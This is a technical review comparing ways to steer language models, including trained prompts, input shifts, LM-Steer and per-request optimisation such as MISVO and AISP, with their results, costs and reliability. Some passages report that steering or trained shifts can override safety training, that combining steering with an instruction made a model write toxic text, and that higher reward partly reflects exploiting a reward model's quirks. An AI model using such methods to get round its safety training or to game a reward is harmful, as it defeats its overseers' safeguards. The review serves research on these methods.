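| Prompt tuning, 20 vectors | 33.6 | 35.0 | 25.1 | 28.2 |
| TinyTE | 32.2 | 36.2 | 24.0 | 27.3 |
| TinyTE, gated | 33.1 | 36.4 | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| Training all input embeddings | 35.2 | 37.1 | 22.6 | 24.8 |
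| LoRA | 37.1 | 39.0 | 25.9 | 27.7 |

With the same number of trained values, TinyTE did better than prompt tuning on summaries and worse on translation. The same was true on Qwen2.5 7B, though by narrow margins. Tavares and colleagues suspect that the shift harms Czech more because the tokenizer splits Czech words into more tokens. LoRA was clearly best on summaries, but it trained 14 to 23 million values.

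The gains over the unmodified models look larger than they are. Tavares and colleagues counted every formatting error as a mistake, and correcting the unmodified Gemma's translations took more than seven word edits per reference word, which suggests that it wrote a lot of extra text. Much of the shift's effect was probably to make Gemma use the expected format.

Format also affected the results on five SuperGLUE tasks. On Llama 3.1, one shift trained on all five tasks averaged 84.1, compared with 78.3 for a single soft-prompt vector trained the same way. On Gemma and Qwen, prompt tuning scored zero on COPA, the test of cause and effect, because the models never produced an answer in the right form.

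The base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no training in following instructions, repeated the request when asked for a poem about a sunset. After Tavares and colleagues trained 4,096 numbers on examples of instructions and answers, it wrote a poem. When GPT-4o graded the answers, TinyTE was comparable to a LoRA with 20 million trained numbers, though the official chat version of Llama 2 was better. Such a small shift is very unlikely to have taught the model to write poems, so the result fits the view that trained vectors mainly bring out existing skills.

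#### Where TinyTE fails

The same training failed on two other models. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 12.0 ROUGE-L and Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 15.2, compared with 35.9 for Llama 2. Repeating the question would have scored 18.6. Qwen often didn't stop writing, and removing the repeated text raised its score to 26.4. Tavares and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model that is large enough and has had broad pretraining, but two failures aren't enough to separate the effect of size from that of pretraining.

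TinyTE also gets much worse on inputs unlike its training data and loses quality on long inputs. On Gemma, its summarisation score fell from 36.2 for the shortest articles to 27.7 for the longest. The gated version's score fell less, from 37.0 to 29.2, and the score for a single soft-prompt vector fell more, from 35.6 to 23.5. Tavares and colleagues also warn that a shift trained on harmful answers can override a model's safety training.

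### Before the first layer or after the last

A shift of the input embeddings can affect attention from the first layer on. Leaving out normalisation and information about word order, the score between positions *i* and *j* becomes

$$(e_i+b)^\top H\,(e_j+b) = e_i^\top H e_j + b^\top H e_j + (e_i+b)^\top H b$$

where *H* again combines the query and key matrices. The last term is the same for every *j*, so it cancels in the softmax. The middle term depends on the token at *j*, so the shift can make the first layer attend more to, say, negations. A prefix can't change the balance between real tokens until the second layer. Every later layer then works with the changed hidden states, so the shift can influence how the model interprets a question.

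A vector $\delta$ added to the last hidden state doesn't pass through any further layers. If $\delta$ is always the same, it amounts to a soft blacklist. Like LM-Steer, it can't correct the model's misreading of a question, except by changing the words the model writes next.

Because $\delta$ is applied late, a server can combine one cached input with any $\delta$, but it has to process the input again for each new *b* or prefix. The gradient for $\delta$ also skips the frozen layers, as in LM-Steer, which makes it feasible to optimise $\delta$ separately for every request.

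### A new vector for each request

The simplest version uses one vector $\delta$ for the whole answer. *SLOT* (2025) optimises $\delta$ for the request and then adds it at every position, which takes almost no extra work per generated token. *CarBoN* (2025) first has the model write several candidate answers, scores them with a reward model and fits $\delta$ to the best ones. It also fits a temperature, a number that controls how concentrated the probabilities are on the top tokens.

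Other methods use a separate vector for each position in the answer. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) introduced AISP, which finds these vectors by trial and error. It adds random noise to the last hidden state at every position, generates 32 answers and scores them. The next round's noise is centred on an average of this round's noise, weighted towards the answers with high rewards. After 32 rounds, AISP returns the best of all 1,024 answers.

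The baseline is best-of-N sampling, which generates *N* ordinary answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. When both methods generated the same number of answers, AISP achieved a higher average reward in all 12 combinations of dataset, language model and reward model.

AISP's advantage over best-of-N was smaller than its gain in reward suggested when Kanai and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two methods' answers. Averaged over six combinations of models, GPT-4 preferred AISP in 46 percent of comparisons and best-of-N in 38 percent on SHP, a set of questions and preferred answers from people online. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's conversation data, the figures were 39 and 37 percent. Some of the extra reward therefore seems to reflect quirks in the reward model's scoring rather than better answers.

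### MISVO: a penalty for changing the probabilities

Strong steering toward an imperfect reward can damage the text. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a penalty for vectors that move the model away from its original behaviour. The method is called Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization (MISVO).

For each request *x*, an external evaluator gives every complete answer *y* a reward *R*(*x*, *y*). The evaluator can be a reward model or a set of software tests, since MISVO needs only the score. It adds a vector $u_t$ to the last hidden state at each answer position *t*, starting from zero. In every round the model writes *K* answers, and the software updates all the vectors:

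$$u_t \leftarrow u_t + \eta\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(R_i - \bar R_i\big)\big(e_{y_t^{(i)}} - \bar e_t^{(i)}\big) - \lambda F_t u_t\right]$$

Here $\bar R_i$ is the average reward of the other answers, $e_{y_t^{(i)}}$ is the output embedding of the token at position *t* in answer *i*, and $\bar e_t^{(i)}$ is the average output embedding at that position, weighted by the model's token probabilities. If an answer's reward is higher than $\bar R_i$, the update makes its tokens more likely. The step size is $\eta$, the strength of the penalty is $\lambda$, and the matrix $F_t$ determines the penalty for each direction.

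#### Deriving the penalty

Let *U* be the matrix whose rows are the output word embeddings, and let *p* be the original probabilities at one position. A shift $\delta$ changes the logit of token *v* by $a_v = e_v \cdot \delta$ and the probabilities to *p′*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_v p'_v \log\frac{p'_v}{p_v} = \mathbb{E}_{p'}[a] - \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{a}]$$

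where $\mathbb{E}_p$ is the average over tokens weighted by *p*. For a small shift, the first term is about $\mathbb{E}_p[a] + \mathrm{Var}_p(a)$ and the second is about $\mathbb{E}_p[a] + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}_p(a)$. Subtracting gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p' \,\|\, p) \approx \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}_p(a) = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top U^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)U\,\delta$$

The penalty is thus half the variance of the logit changes, weighting each token by its original probability. The matrix between $\delta^\top$ and $\delta$ is the Fisher information matrix, and $F_t$ is its average over the first round of answers, which the model writes without steering.

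The table gives the penalty and the exact divergence for several shifts, using a two-word vocabulary with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Shift $\delta$ | Original probabilities | Penalty | Exact divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 50% and 50% | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 1% and 99% | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| (2, −2) | 50% and 50% | 2.00 | 0.60 |
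| (2, −2) | 1% and 99% | 0.08 | 0.99 |

The first two shifts have the same length, but (0.1, 0.1) raises both logits equally, so it doesn't change the probabilities. When the model is almost certain of the next word, (0.1, −0.1) matters about 25 times less than when it is undecided. A penalty on the length of $\delta$ would be the same in all three cases.

The last two rows show that for large shifts the approximation can be far too high or, when steering promotes an unlikely word, far too low. Entesari and colleagues prove that when the vectors are small, the penalty's gradient matches the gradient of the divergence for the whole answer, but they acknowledge that this guarantees nothing for large vectors.

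#### Results

Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO on four models with 1.2 to 14 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2, a small reward model, scored the answers to 500 SHP questions. For 120 programming problems from MBPP+, the reward was the share of tests the program passed. Each method generated 256 answers per request for the two smallest models and 1,024 for the other two. The table gives the reward of the best answer, averaged over three runs. For AISP on MBPP+, the table uses the better of two settings.

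| Model and task | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B, SHP | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B, SHP | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| Llama 3 8B, SHP | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| Phi-4 14B, SHP | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B, MBPP+ | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, MBPP+ | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP+ | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

Entesari and colleagues count six wins out of seven for MISVO, but on the programming problems it only tied with best-of-N on Llama 3. Its leads on the other two models were about as large as the variation between runs. MISVO's answers were about as varied and as relevant to the question as those from best-of-N.

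The same reward was used to guide MISVO's search and to score its answers, so these scores don't show that people would prefer those answers. The GPT-4 comparisons for AISP suggest that an independent judge would see a smaller gain.

The evidence for the penalty itself is stronger. Entesari and colleagues measured the total divergence from the original model across all positions in an answer, using LFM2.5 on 100 SHP questions.

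| Method | Reward | Length of the added vectors | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| Same method without a penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Same method with a penalty on length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | – | – |

Compared with unpenalised steering, MISVO's vectors were 28 percent shorter, but the divergence was 71 percent lower. Shortening the vectors without changing their direction would reduce a quadratic penalty by only about half, so the directions probably matter too. The vectors hardly moved under the penalty on length, and a weaker penalty might have done better. The differences in reward are small compared with the variation between questions.

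### Optimising at each request or training once

MISVO has to repeat its search for every request. At up to 512 tokens each, 256 answers add up to as many as 131,000 generated tokens, of which the user sees at most 512. Entesari and colleagues timed the methods on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre graphics processor.

| Method | Time, LFM2.5 1.2B | Time, Gemma 3 4B | Peak memory, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
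| Best-of-N | 24 s | 79 s | 12.2 GB |
| AISP | 43 s | 196 s | 10.5 GB |
| MISVO | 49 s | 167 s | 38.8 GB |

MISVO took about twice as long as best-of-N to generate the same number of answers. In that time, best-of-N could have produced roughly twice as many, which would have narrowed MISVO's lead in reward.

At 167 seconds each, a thousand requests to Gemma would take 46 hours one after another. A TinyTE shift or an LM-Steer matrix also takes time to train, but afterwards it adds very little work per request. MISVO's vectors can't be reused for another question, because each belongs to one position in the answer to one question. For Llama 3 8B, a 512-token answer requires optimising 2.1 million numbers, more than LM-Steer's whole matrix for GPT-2 large contains.

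For a stable goal such as less toxic text, training once therefore takes far less compute. Optimising at each request makes sense when the goal comes with the request, as with a program that must pass a particular set of tests, and a good answer is worth waiting a minute or more for.

RE-Control, an earlier method, combines the two approaches. It trains a value function, a network that predicts the final reward from the current hidden state, and uses the network's gradient to compute the added vectors during each answer. According to Kanai and colleagues, the training data came from 349,000 prompts. In their tests, RE-Control got lower rewards than best-of-N in all 12 combinations, though best-of-N chose from 1,024 answers.

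## How the methods compare in effect and cost

No published experiment appears to test prefix tuning, suffix tuning and LM-Steer on the same model with the same data. Li and Liang compared a prefix with an infix, and later studies compared LM-Steer with activation steering and with DExperts, but nobody seems to have tested LM-Steer against a trained prompt. Han and colleagues mention prefix tuning as related work but leave it out of their main tables. They point out that such work had other applications, such as multi-task learning, and had not shown that its vectors transfer between models or allow flexible control.

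Research on activation steering has a similar gap. Bao and colleagues leave out prefix tuning partly because earlier steering papers did. They also argue that a prefix takes attention away from the real tokens, which may suppress useful information, and that changing the output of attention is generally less effective than changing the hidden state directly. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has tested them on this task.

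### Which indirect comparisons are fair

Scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same frozen model, openings, scorer and decoding (the rule for drawing tokens from the model's probabilities). Han and colleagues use nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, so the model draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90 percent. Without this threshold, the model would draw more rare words, and a single toxic continuation out of 25 is enough to raise the maximum toxicity for a prompt. The scorer can also change, because Perspective API is a commercial product that its owner can update.

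The closest comparison between LM-Steer and a trained prompt, Zhang and Song's DisCup, is on sentiment, with both methods running on GPT-2 large. After neutral openings, 95.0 percent of DisCup's continuations were positive, compared with 90.7 percent for LM-Steer. After negative openings, the figures were 65.0 and 41.2 percent. Both papers also report the same results for DExperts, 94.5 percent after neutral openings and 36.4 percent after negative ones. This suggests that they used the same openings and classifier, although both may have copied the DExperts results from an earlier paper.

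This is moderate evidence that a well-trained prompt controls sentiment better than LM-Steer when the opening text has the opposite sentiment to the target. However, the overlap between DisCup's teacher and the grading classifier may have raised DisCup's score, and a larger steering value might have raised LM-Steer's score but made its text somewhat less fluent.

The toxicity results of the same two papers are not comparable, because one reports an average and the other a maximum. Their fluency figures for DExperts don't match either, with a perplexity of 49.7 in one paper and 32.4 in the other, so the set-ups must differ.

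Results on larger models are even harder to compare. A prefix and LM-Steer each reduced toxicity on Llama 2 7B, but Cai and colleagues tested the prefix with openings from RealToxicityPrompts, while Lu and colleagues tested LM-Steer with openings about minority groups. They also measured toxicity differently, so we can't use these results to rank the methods.

Copied baselines add to the problem. *From Black Box to Controller* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroSteer, which steers GPT-2 small by amplifying selected features of its hidden states. The paper's sentiment table repeats Han and colleagues' figures for LM-Steer, LoRA and DExperts to the second decimal, so the LoRA run that apparently failed still represents the method in a paper from October 2026. The table also compares NeuroSteer with versions of LM-Steer and DExperts that ran on a model more than six times as large.

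### Costs for a model with 8 billion parameters

Costs are easier to compare because they follow from the shape of the model. Take a model with 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. A key or value then has 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers per layer, while a query has the full 4,096. The number of trained parameters is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{20 vectors at the input embeddings:}\quad & 20 \times 4{,}096 = 81{,}920\\
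\text{20-position prefix at every layer:}\quad & 20 \times 32 \times 2 \times 1{,}024 = 1{,}310{,}720\\
\text{rank-8 LoRA on queries and values:}\quad & 32 \times 8 \times (8{,}192 + 5{,}120) = 3{,}407{,}872\\
\text{LM-Steer:}\quad & 4{,}096 \times 4{,}096 = 16{,}777{,}216
\end{aligned}$$

In the LoRA line, 8,192 is the sum of the query matrix's input and output widths (4,096 + 4,096), and 5,120 is the same sum for the value matrix (4,096 + 1,024). A suffix has as many parameters as a prefix of the same kind and length.

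The next table adds each method's file size at 16-bit precision, the context space it uses, and the extra multiplications it needs for each new token. For comparison, the frozen model needs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token.

| Method | File size | Context positions | Extra multiplications per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 vectors at the input embeddings | 160 KiB | 20 | 5.2 million (0.07%) |
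| 20-position prefix at every layer | 2.5 MiB | 20 | 5.2 million (0.07%) |
| Rank-8 LoRA, not merged | 6.5 MiB | 0 | 3.4 million (0.04%) |
| Rank-8 LoRA, merged | none beyond the model | 0 | 0 |
| LM-Steer | 32 MiB | 0 | 16.8 million (0.2%) |
| Written instruction of 100 tokens | under 1 KiB | 100 | 26 million (0.3%) |

The two kinds of trained prompt differ sixteenfold in file size but use the same amount of memory when running. Each position needs 128 KiB of cache, so 20 positions take 2.5 MiB. They fill about 0.24 percent of an 8,192-token context. Recomputing an input-level suffix for each request takes about as much arithmetic as generating 20 more tokens, although the model can process the suffix positions in parallel.

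LM-Steer takes no space in the context, but its file is the largest and it adds more arithmetic per token than a short prefix does. A developer who needs only one style can avoid the extra arithmetic by multiplying the matrix into the output word embeddings beforehand, provided the model doesn't also use them as input embeddings. Matrices for a thousand styles would take about 34 GB, more than twice the size of the model, compared with 0.16 GB for a thousand sets of 20 input vectors.

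None of these additions would be noticeable in most applications. LM-Steer's cheaper training makes a larger difference.

#### Why LM-Steer is not always smaller than LoRA

Han and colleagues report that on GPT-2 large, LM-Steer's matrix is 9 percent of the size of LoRA. For the 8-billion-parameter model above, the matrix is almost five times as large as the LoRA.

Most of this reversal comes from the choice of LoRA. LM-Steer has 1.6 million parameters on GPT-2 large, so the LoRA in that comparison must have had about 18 million. A rank-8 LoRA on the queries and values of GPT-2 large would have had only 1.5 million, slightly fewer than LM-Steer. The rest comes from the shape of the model, because LM-Steer's matrix grows with the square of the width, while a LoRA of fixed rank grows with the width times the number of layers. Larger LoRAs are also common, such as the one Belanec and colleagues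 trained on Llama 3 8B, which had 15 million parameters, close to LM-Steer's 16.8 million on the same model.

The ranking by effect is no more portable, because LoRA's training in those tests probably went wrong.

#### The cost of simply writing a prompt

In the blog post *On representation steering*, Wu (2025) argues that papers on steering often claim their methods need little computation without comparing them to a written prompt, which also needs very little. Wu estimates that even a 400-token prompt adds well under 1 percent to the computation once the context reaches a few thousand tokens.

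That estimate is somewhat too low for the model above, because it assumes keys and values of 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. In that model, 400 tokens add about 105 million multiplications per new token, a little over 1 percent of the computation, and take up 50 MiB of cache. The argument still holds, because saving 1 percent of the computation is a weak reason to train anything. A trained attachment is worth using only if it controls the model better.

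### Prefix tuning against other trained methods

Of the broader comparisons, the one that tests prefix tuning most directly comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*. They describe soft prompts as often far from optimal and as causing "significant inference overhead". Their own method, LoReFT, trains a change to the hidden states at a few positions at the start and end of the prompt:

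$$h' = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix *R* selects a few directions in the hidden state *h*. LoReFT replaces the values along those directions with $Wh + b$ and leaves the rest of *h* unchanged. The change therefore depends on the hidden state, whereas ordinary activation steering always adds the same vector.

The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of commonsense reasoning and four of arithmetic, using the first LLaMA models.

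| Method | Trained share of 7B model | Commonsense, 7B | Commonsense, 13B | Arithmetic, 7B | Arithmetic, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | 0.039% | 64.6 | 68.4 | 35.0 | 38.8 |
| LoRA | 0.826% | 74.7 | 80.5 | 46.9 | 51.1 |
| LoReFT | 0.031% | 80.2 | 83.3 | 42.6 | 49.6 |

Prefix tuning came last in every column. Parameter count can't fully explain this, since LoReFT had fewer parameters. But the scores for prefix tuning and LoRA come from earlier papers, and one dataset accounts for much of the gap between them. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, the 7B model scored 42.1 with a prefix and 78.1 with LoRA. Without that dataset, LoRA's lead on commonsense reasoning shrinks from 10.1 to 6.4 points. Gupta and colleagues later trained prefixes that did about as well as LoRA on difficult science questions, so the ranking may depend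 on how well the prefix is trained.

The prefixes in these tests are too short for the complaint about overhead to apply. On LLaMA-7B, a prefix with 0.039 percent of the parameters has about ten positions, which add very little computation. Overhead matters more for prefixes of hundreds of positions. The tests don't include suffix tuning or LM-Steer, and they measure reasoning, so they provide little evidence about toxicity or style.

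### Written prompts against steering: AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the source of Bao and colleagues' concept tasks, also compares steering with written prompts and fine-tuning. The researchers built four sets of 500 concepts, two for Gemma-2-2B and two for Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. For the written baseline, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the researchers put it before the user's instruction.

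The researchers then used each method to generate answers to ten instructions per concept, with up to 128 tokens per answer. They ran the steering methods at 14 strengths, picked the best strength on five of the instructions and scored the method on the other five. For each model, the table gives the overall score, from 0 to 2, averaged over the two concept sets.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
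|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts per set) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector that also detects the concept | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Steering vector from average differences | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Steering vector trained on the likelihood of good answers | 0.04 | 0.02 |

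Prompting came first overall and fine-tuning (including LoReFT and LoRA) second. Prompting led only on the 9B model and tied with LoReFT on the 2B model. The 9B model is presumably better at following instructions, which would help a written prompt more than a trained vector. The task also suits prompting, since "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is easy to put into words. Zhu and Zhu found that which of the two works better depends on the task.

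AxBench includes none of the three methods covered here. A soft prompt could in principle start from the embeddings of the written prompt and improve on it, but nobody has tested this on AxBench. LM-Steer may do poorly, because it acts after the last layer and the better steering vectors scored lower at later layers. ReFT-r1, for instance, dropped from 0.63 at layer 20 of the 9B model to 0.40 at layer 31. However, each layer was tested on a different set of concepts, which may explain part of the drop.

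### A better training objective: RePS

Later in 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that much of steering's poor result was due to training. Their objective, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), uses two answers to each instruction *x*: an ordinary answer *y* and an answer $y^c$ that contains the concept. It compares their probabilities under the steered model:

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|}\log p(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x), \qquad \beta^+ = \max\{\log p_0(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y^c \mid x),\ 1\}$$

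Here *p* is the steered model, $p_0$ is the unmodified model, and |*y*| is the number of tokens in *y*. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(\Delta^+)$, which makes the answer with the concept more probable and the ordinary answer less probable. The factor $\beta^+$ gives more weight to answers that are less probable under the unmodified model. For example, if the log-probabilities of *y* and $y^c$ are −40 and −55, the factor is 15. A second term rewards the ordinary answer when the steering direction is removed from the hidden states.

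An earlier objective, BiPO, measures both answers against the unmodified model, as DPO does, and scored only about 0.2 with steering vectors. Wu and colleagues suspect that it keeps the model too close to its original behaviour. The unmodified model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, for example. A soft prompt trained with DPO might have the same problem if the wanted behaviour is very unusual, but polite text is not very unusual.

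The table gives AxBench scores, again averaged over the concept sets for the 2B and 9B models. "Likelihood" means training only on the probability of answers that contain the concept.

| Method and objective | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Steering vector, likelihood | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
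| LoRA, likelihood | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT, likelihood | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

LoRA with RePS beat prompting on the smallest model, but prompting did clearly better on the three larger ones. On the two largest, RePS was barely better than likelihood training for steering vectors and LoRA. Scores for the Gemma-3 models aren't comparable with the others, because the Gemma-3 tests used a different set of 100 concepts and allowed answers of up to 768 tokens.

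A steering vector trained on likelihood, rather than the new objective, improved the most, from 0.02 on Gemma-2-9B in the first AxBench study to 0.68 in this one. This time, Wu and colleagues varied the steering strength at random during training, which they say made training much more stable, and tried 72 combinations of settings for each pairing of method and objective. If training details can make that much difference, a low score for prefix tuning or LM-Steer in a single study is weak evidence against either method.

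Steering did better than prompting in a test where the model had to avoid certain behaviours while users told it to ignore its instructions. On Gemma-3-27B, the RePS vector scored 0.73, while a written instruction scored 0.28 when placed before the user's request and 0.14 when placed after it. In a separate test without such attacks, prompting suppressed ordinary concepts better than steering, scoring 1.26 against 1.03. A user can't turn off a steering vector by asking. The same should be true of a soft prompt or an LM-Steer matrix, but the study tested only steering vectors against these attacks. It mentions prefix tuning as related work and doesn't include suffix tuning or LM-Steer.

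### Steering beside fine-tuning

In the position paper *From Weights to Activations* (April 2026), Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues rate prompting, fine-tuning, soft prompts, LoRA and activation steering on eight qualities instead of comparing their scores. These qualities include reliability, data efficiency and how easily a developer can undo the change. They recommend updating the weights for broad and permanent changes, parameter-efficient methods for modular ones, prompting for quick experiments, and activation steering for local or temporary changes.

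The ratings summarise earlier studies, and Ostermann and colleagues call them "indicative rather than definitive". Soft prompts and LoRA have identical ratings on all eight criteria, so the ratings don't help a developer choose between them. Suffix tuning and LM-Steer are not rated. Ostermann and colleagues note that steering papers mostly compare steering methods with each other or with prompting, and they call for shared tests that include fine-tuning.

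### What a common test would need

Miehling and colleagues built IBM's steering toolkit partly to compare steering methods, although their paper doesn't test any of the three discussed here. The toolkit sorts methods by whether they change the input, the model's structure, its hidden states or its output. LM-Steer could fit more than one category, because the same steer can be written as a change to the embeddings, the last hidden state or the logits. Whatever a method's category, the toolkit runs it on the same base model, data and metrics as the others, alongside an unsteered baseline. Users can set the number of answers per prompt and a range of steering strengths.

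Comparisons need to cover a range of strengths, because a test at a single strength could rank two methods in the wrong order. In one example, Miehling and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-1.5B by increasing its attention to the instructions, and tried six strengths from 5 to 30. Beyond about 10 to 15, the answers got worse and the model followed the instructions less well.

For the three methods in this report, a fair test would also need the following:

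- The same labelled examples for every method, including examples of unwanted text.
- The same effort spent on finding good training settings, and several random seeds.
- Results at equal quality, such as toxicity at the same perplexity and the same MMLU accuracy. LM-Steer has a steering value for this, but a soft prompt has no such control, so the researchers would have to train several prompts with different losses or lengths.
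- A carefully written prompt and a well-trained LoRA as baselines.

Such a test would take a lot of computing time. Miehling and colleagues' toolkit runs on Hugging Face's standard library, which is much slower than specialised serving software, and they report practical difficulty with large benchmarks such as MMLU.

### Summary by placement

The table below combines results from different models and tests, so it can't be used to rank the methods. The parameter counts are for the 8-billion-parameter model above. A dagger (†) marks a cell, or part of one, that is not supported by a direct test.

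| Placement | Trained numbers | Cost in use | Strength of control | Quality loss | Best-supported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the input (20 vectors) | 81,920 at the input embeddings, 1.31 million at every layer | 20 context positions, cached once for all requests | Strong on sentiment with a classifier-based loss; 29–39% less toxicity on 7B and 8B models | Higher perplexity with a classifier-based loss (40 against 27); effect on general skill unclear† | Many writing tasks on one frozen model |
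| After the input (20 vectors) | Same as before the input | 20 context positions; switching suffixes keeps the cached input | 93–97% German answers with a separate suffix for each question; toxicity† | Unknown† | Several outputs from one long document† |
| Every input embedding (one shared shift) | 4,096 | Almost none | Good at setting the output format; toxicity† | Worse summaries of long articles | Simple tasks with a fixed format |
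| Output word embeddings (LM-Steer) | 16.8 million | 0.2% more arithmetic per token | 5–40% lower toxicity probability on models of 1.5B to 7B; mixed results on sentiment | 0.9 to 4.5 points lower on MMLU | Less toxic wording |
| Last hidden state, optimised per request (MISVO) | 4,096 per answer token | 49 s per answer on a 1.2B model, 167 s on a 4B model | Higher reward than best-of-N in most tests | Variety and relevance about the same; general skill† | Requests with an automatic score |

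## How far the steered behaviour can be relied on

Most experiments with steered models test short answers to prompts that resemble the training data. A developer relying on such a model also needs to know whether the behaviour holds on unfamiliar inputs and in long conversations, what else the steering changes, what the trained vectors do, and whether they change more than the wording. Much of the recent evidence comes from activation steering, so it applies only indirectly to learned prompts.

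### Unfamiliar inputs

Learned prompts often work well on material unlike their training data. Prefix tuning and prompt tuning beat full fine-tuning on several topics missing from the training data, and SynTra's postfix, trained on lists of names, reduced hallucination in real tasks. But a trained vector can also pick up accidental features of its examples. Zhang and Song's first soft prompt, for instance, made the model write about films.

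Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much an uneven mix of topics in the examples can weaken steering. They built ordinary steering vectors for ten AxBench concepts, first from examples with a natural mix of topics and then from a set in which about 90 percent of the examples came from one group of topics. With the skewed set, the average score fell from 0.57 to 0.31 out of 2, and the vectors pointed largely toward the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means the same direction.

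Their own method keeps only the directions in which hidden states vary more for the wanted concept than for other concepts. It scored 0.54 with the same skewed examples. Contrastive prefixes use a similar remedy.

### Long answers and conversations

A prefix stays in the context for the whole conversation, but it competes with more and more tokens for attention. If every position had the same attention score, a 20-position prefix would get half of the attention after 20 tokens and 1 percent after 2,000. Training can give the prefix higher scores than other tokens. Zhang and Song tested single answers, as did Cai and colleagues, so their results don't show whether the effect fades over many turns. LM-Steer avoids this problem because it shifts the logits of every new token directly.

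Activation steering can last through a long conversation. Xenos and colleagues' method kept a combined score of 80 percent for concept and fluency over 20 turns and eventually matched a written system message, but other steering methods drifted.

The effect of steering could instead build up, because each changed hidden state affects all later tokens through the cache. *VERS* (2026) cites work in which changing the hidden state at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns. To check for this, the researchers steered a reasoning model away from expressing doubt by adding a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer. Steering removed 99 to 100 percent of the detected doubt at every point up to the 50th paragraph, while a random vector of the same length, added at the same places, had no such effect. The steered text did not become more repetitive.

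This is good evidence that occasional steering can stay stable for one long answer. It doesn't show that a single early change would last as long, because the vector was added repeatedly. The test also detected doubt by English marker words, so it could miss doubt expressed in other ways.

Another option is to weaken the steering gradually. Zhu and Zhu tried this on OLMo 3 7B, using strengths that either fell on a fixed schedule or adapted to the text. Several versions controlled the behaviour better than steering only the first one or five tokens, but none consistently improved both control and capability.

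### Invented facts in steered summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Findings of EACL 2026), Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) provide the clearest evidence on side effects in ordinary writing. They steered thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarised chats, news and scientific papers. They computed each steering vector from 100 pairs of contrasting texts and applied it at strengths from −5 to 5.

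Steering worked for topic, sentiment and reading difficulty. On the smallest Llama model, news summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 without steering. A written instruction to be positive raised this to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. On larger models, written instructions were about as effective as steering, and the instructions barely affected the quality of the summaries.

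The summaries got much worse at steering strengths above about 2. At first, the models invented facts that suited the steering, such as happy events that were not in the source. Steering for sentiment caused more of these inventions than steering for reading difficulty, which is mostly a matter of style. At still higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the steering direction. Larger models tolerated stronger steering before this happened.

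Combining a written instruction with moderate steering gave the best balance. On Gemma 3 12B, steering at a strength of 0.5 with an instruction changed sentiment about as much as steering at 1.5 without one. On one Qwen model, however, the combination damaged the summaries more than steering alone at strengths above 1.

Braun and colleagues also tried not applying the vector at any token whose hidden state already lay further toward the target than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the control.

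The study provides little evidence about detoxification, because the unsteered summaries contained almost no toxicity to remove. When the researchers steered toward toxicity instead, safety training resisted it until the steering was so strong that the text degenerated into repeated toxic words. But combining steering with a written instruction made Llama 3B write toxic text at moderate strengths. Safeguards that withstand one method of control may therefore fail when two are combined.

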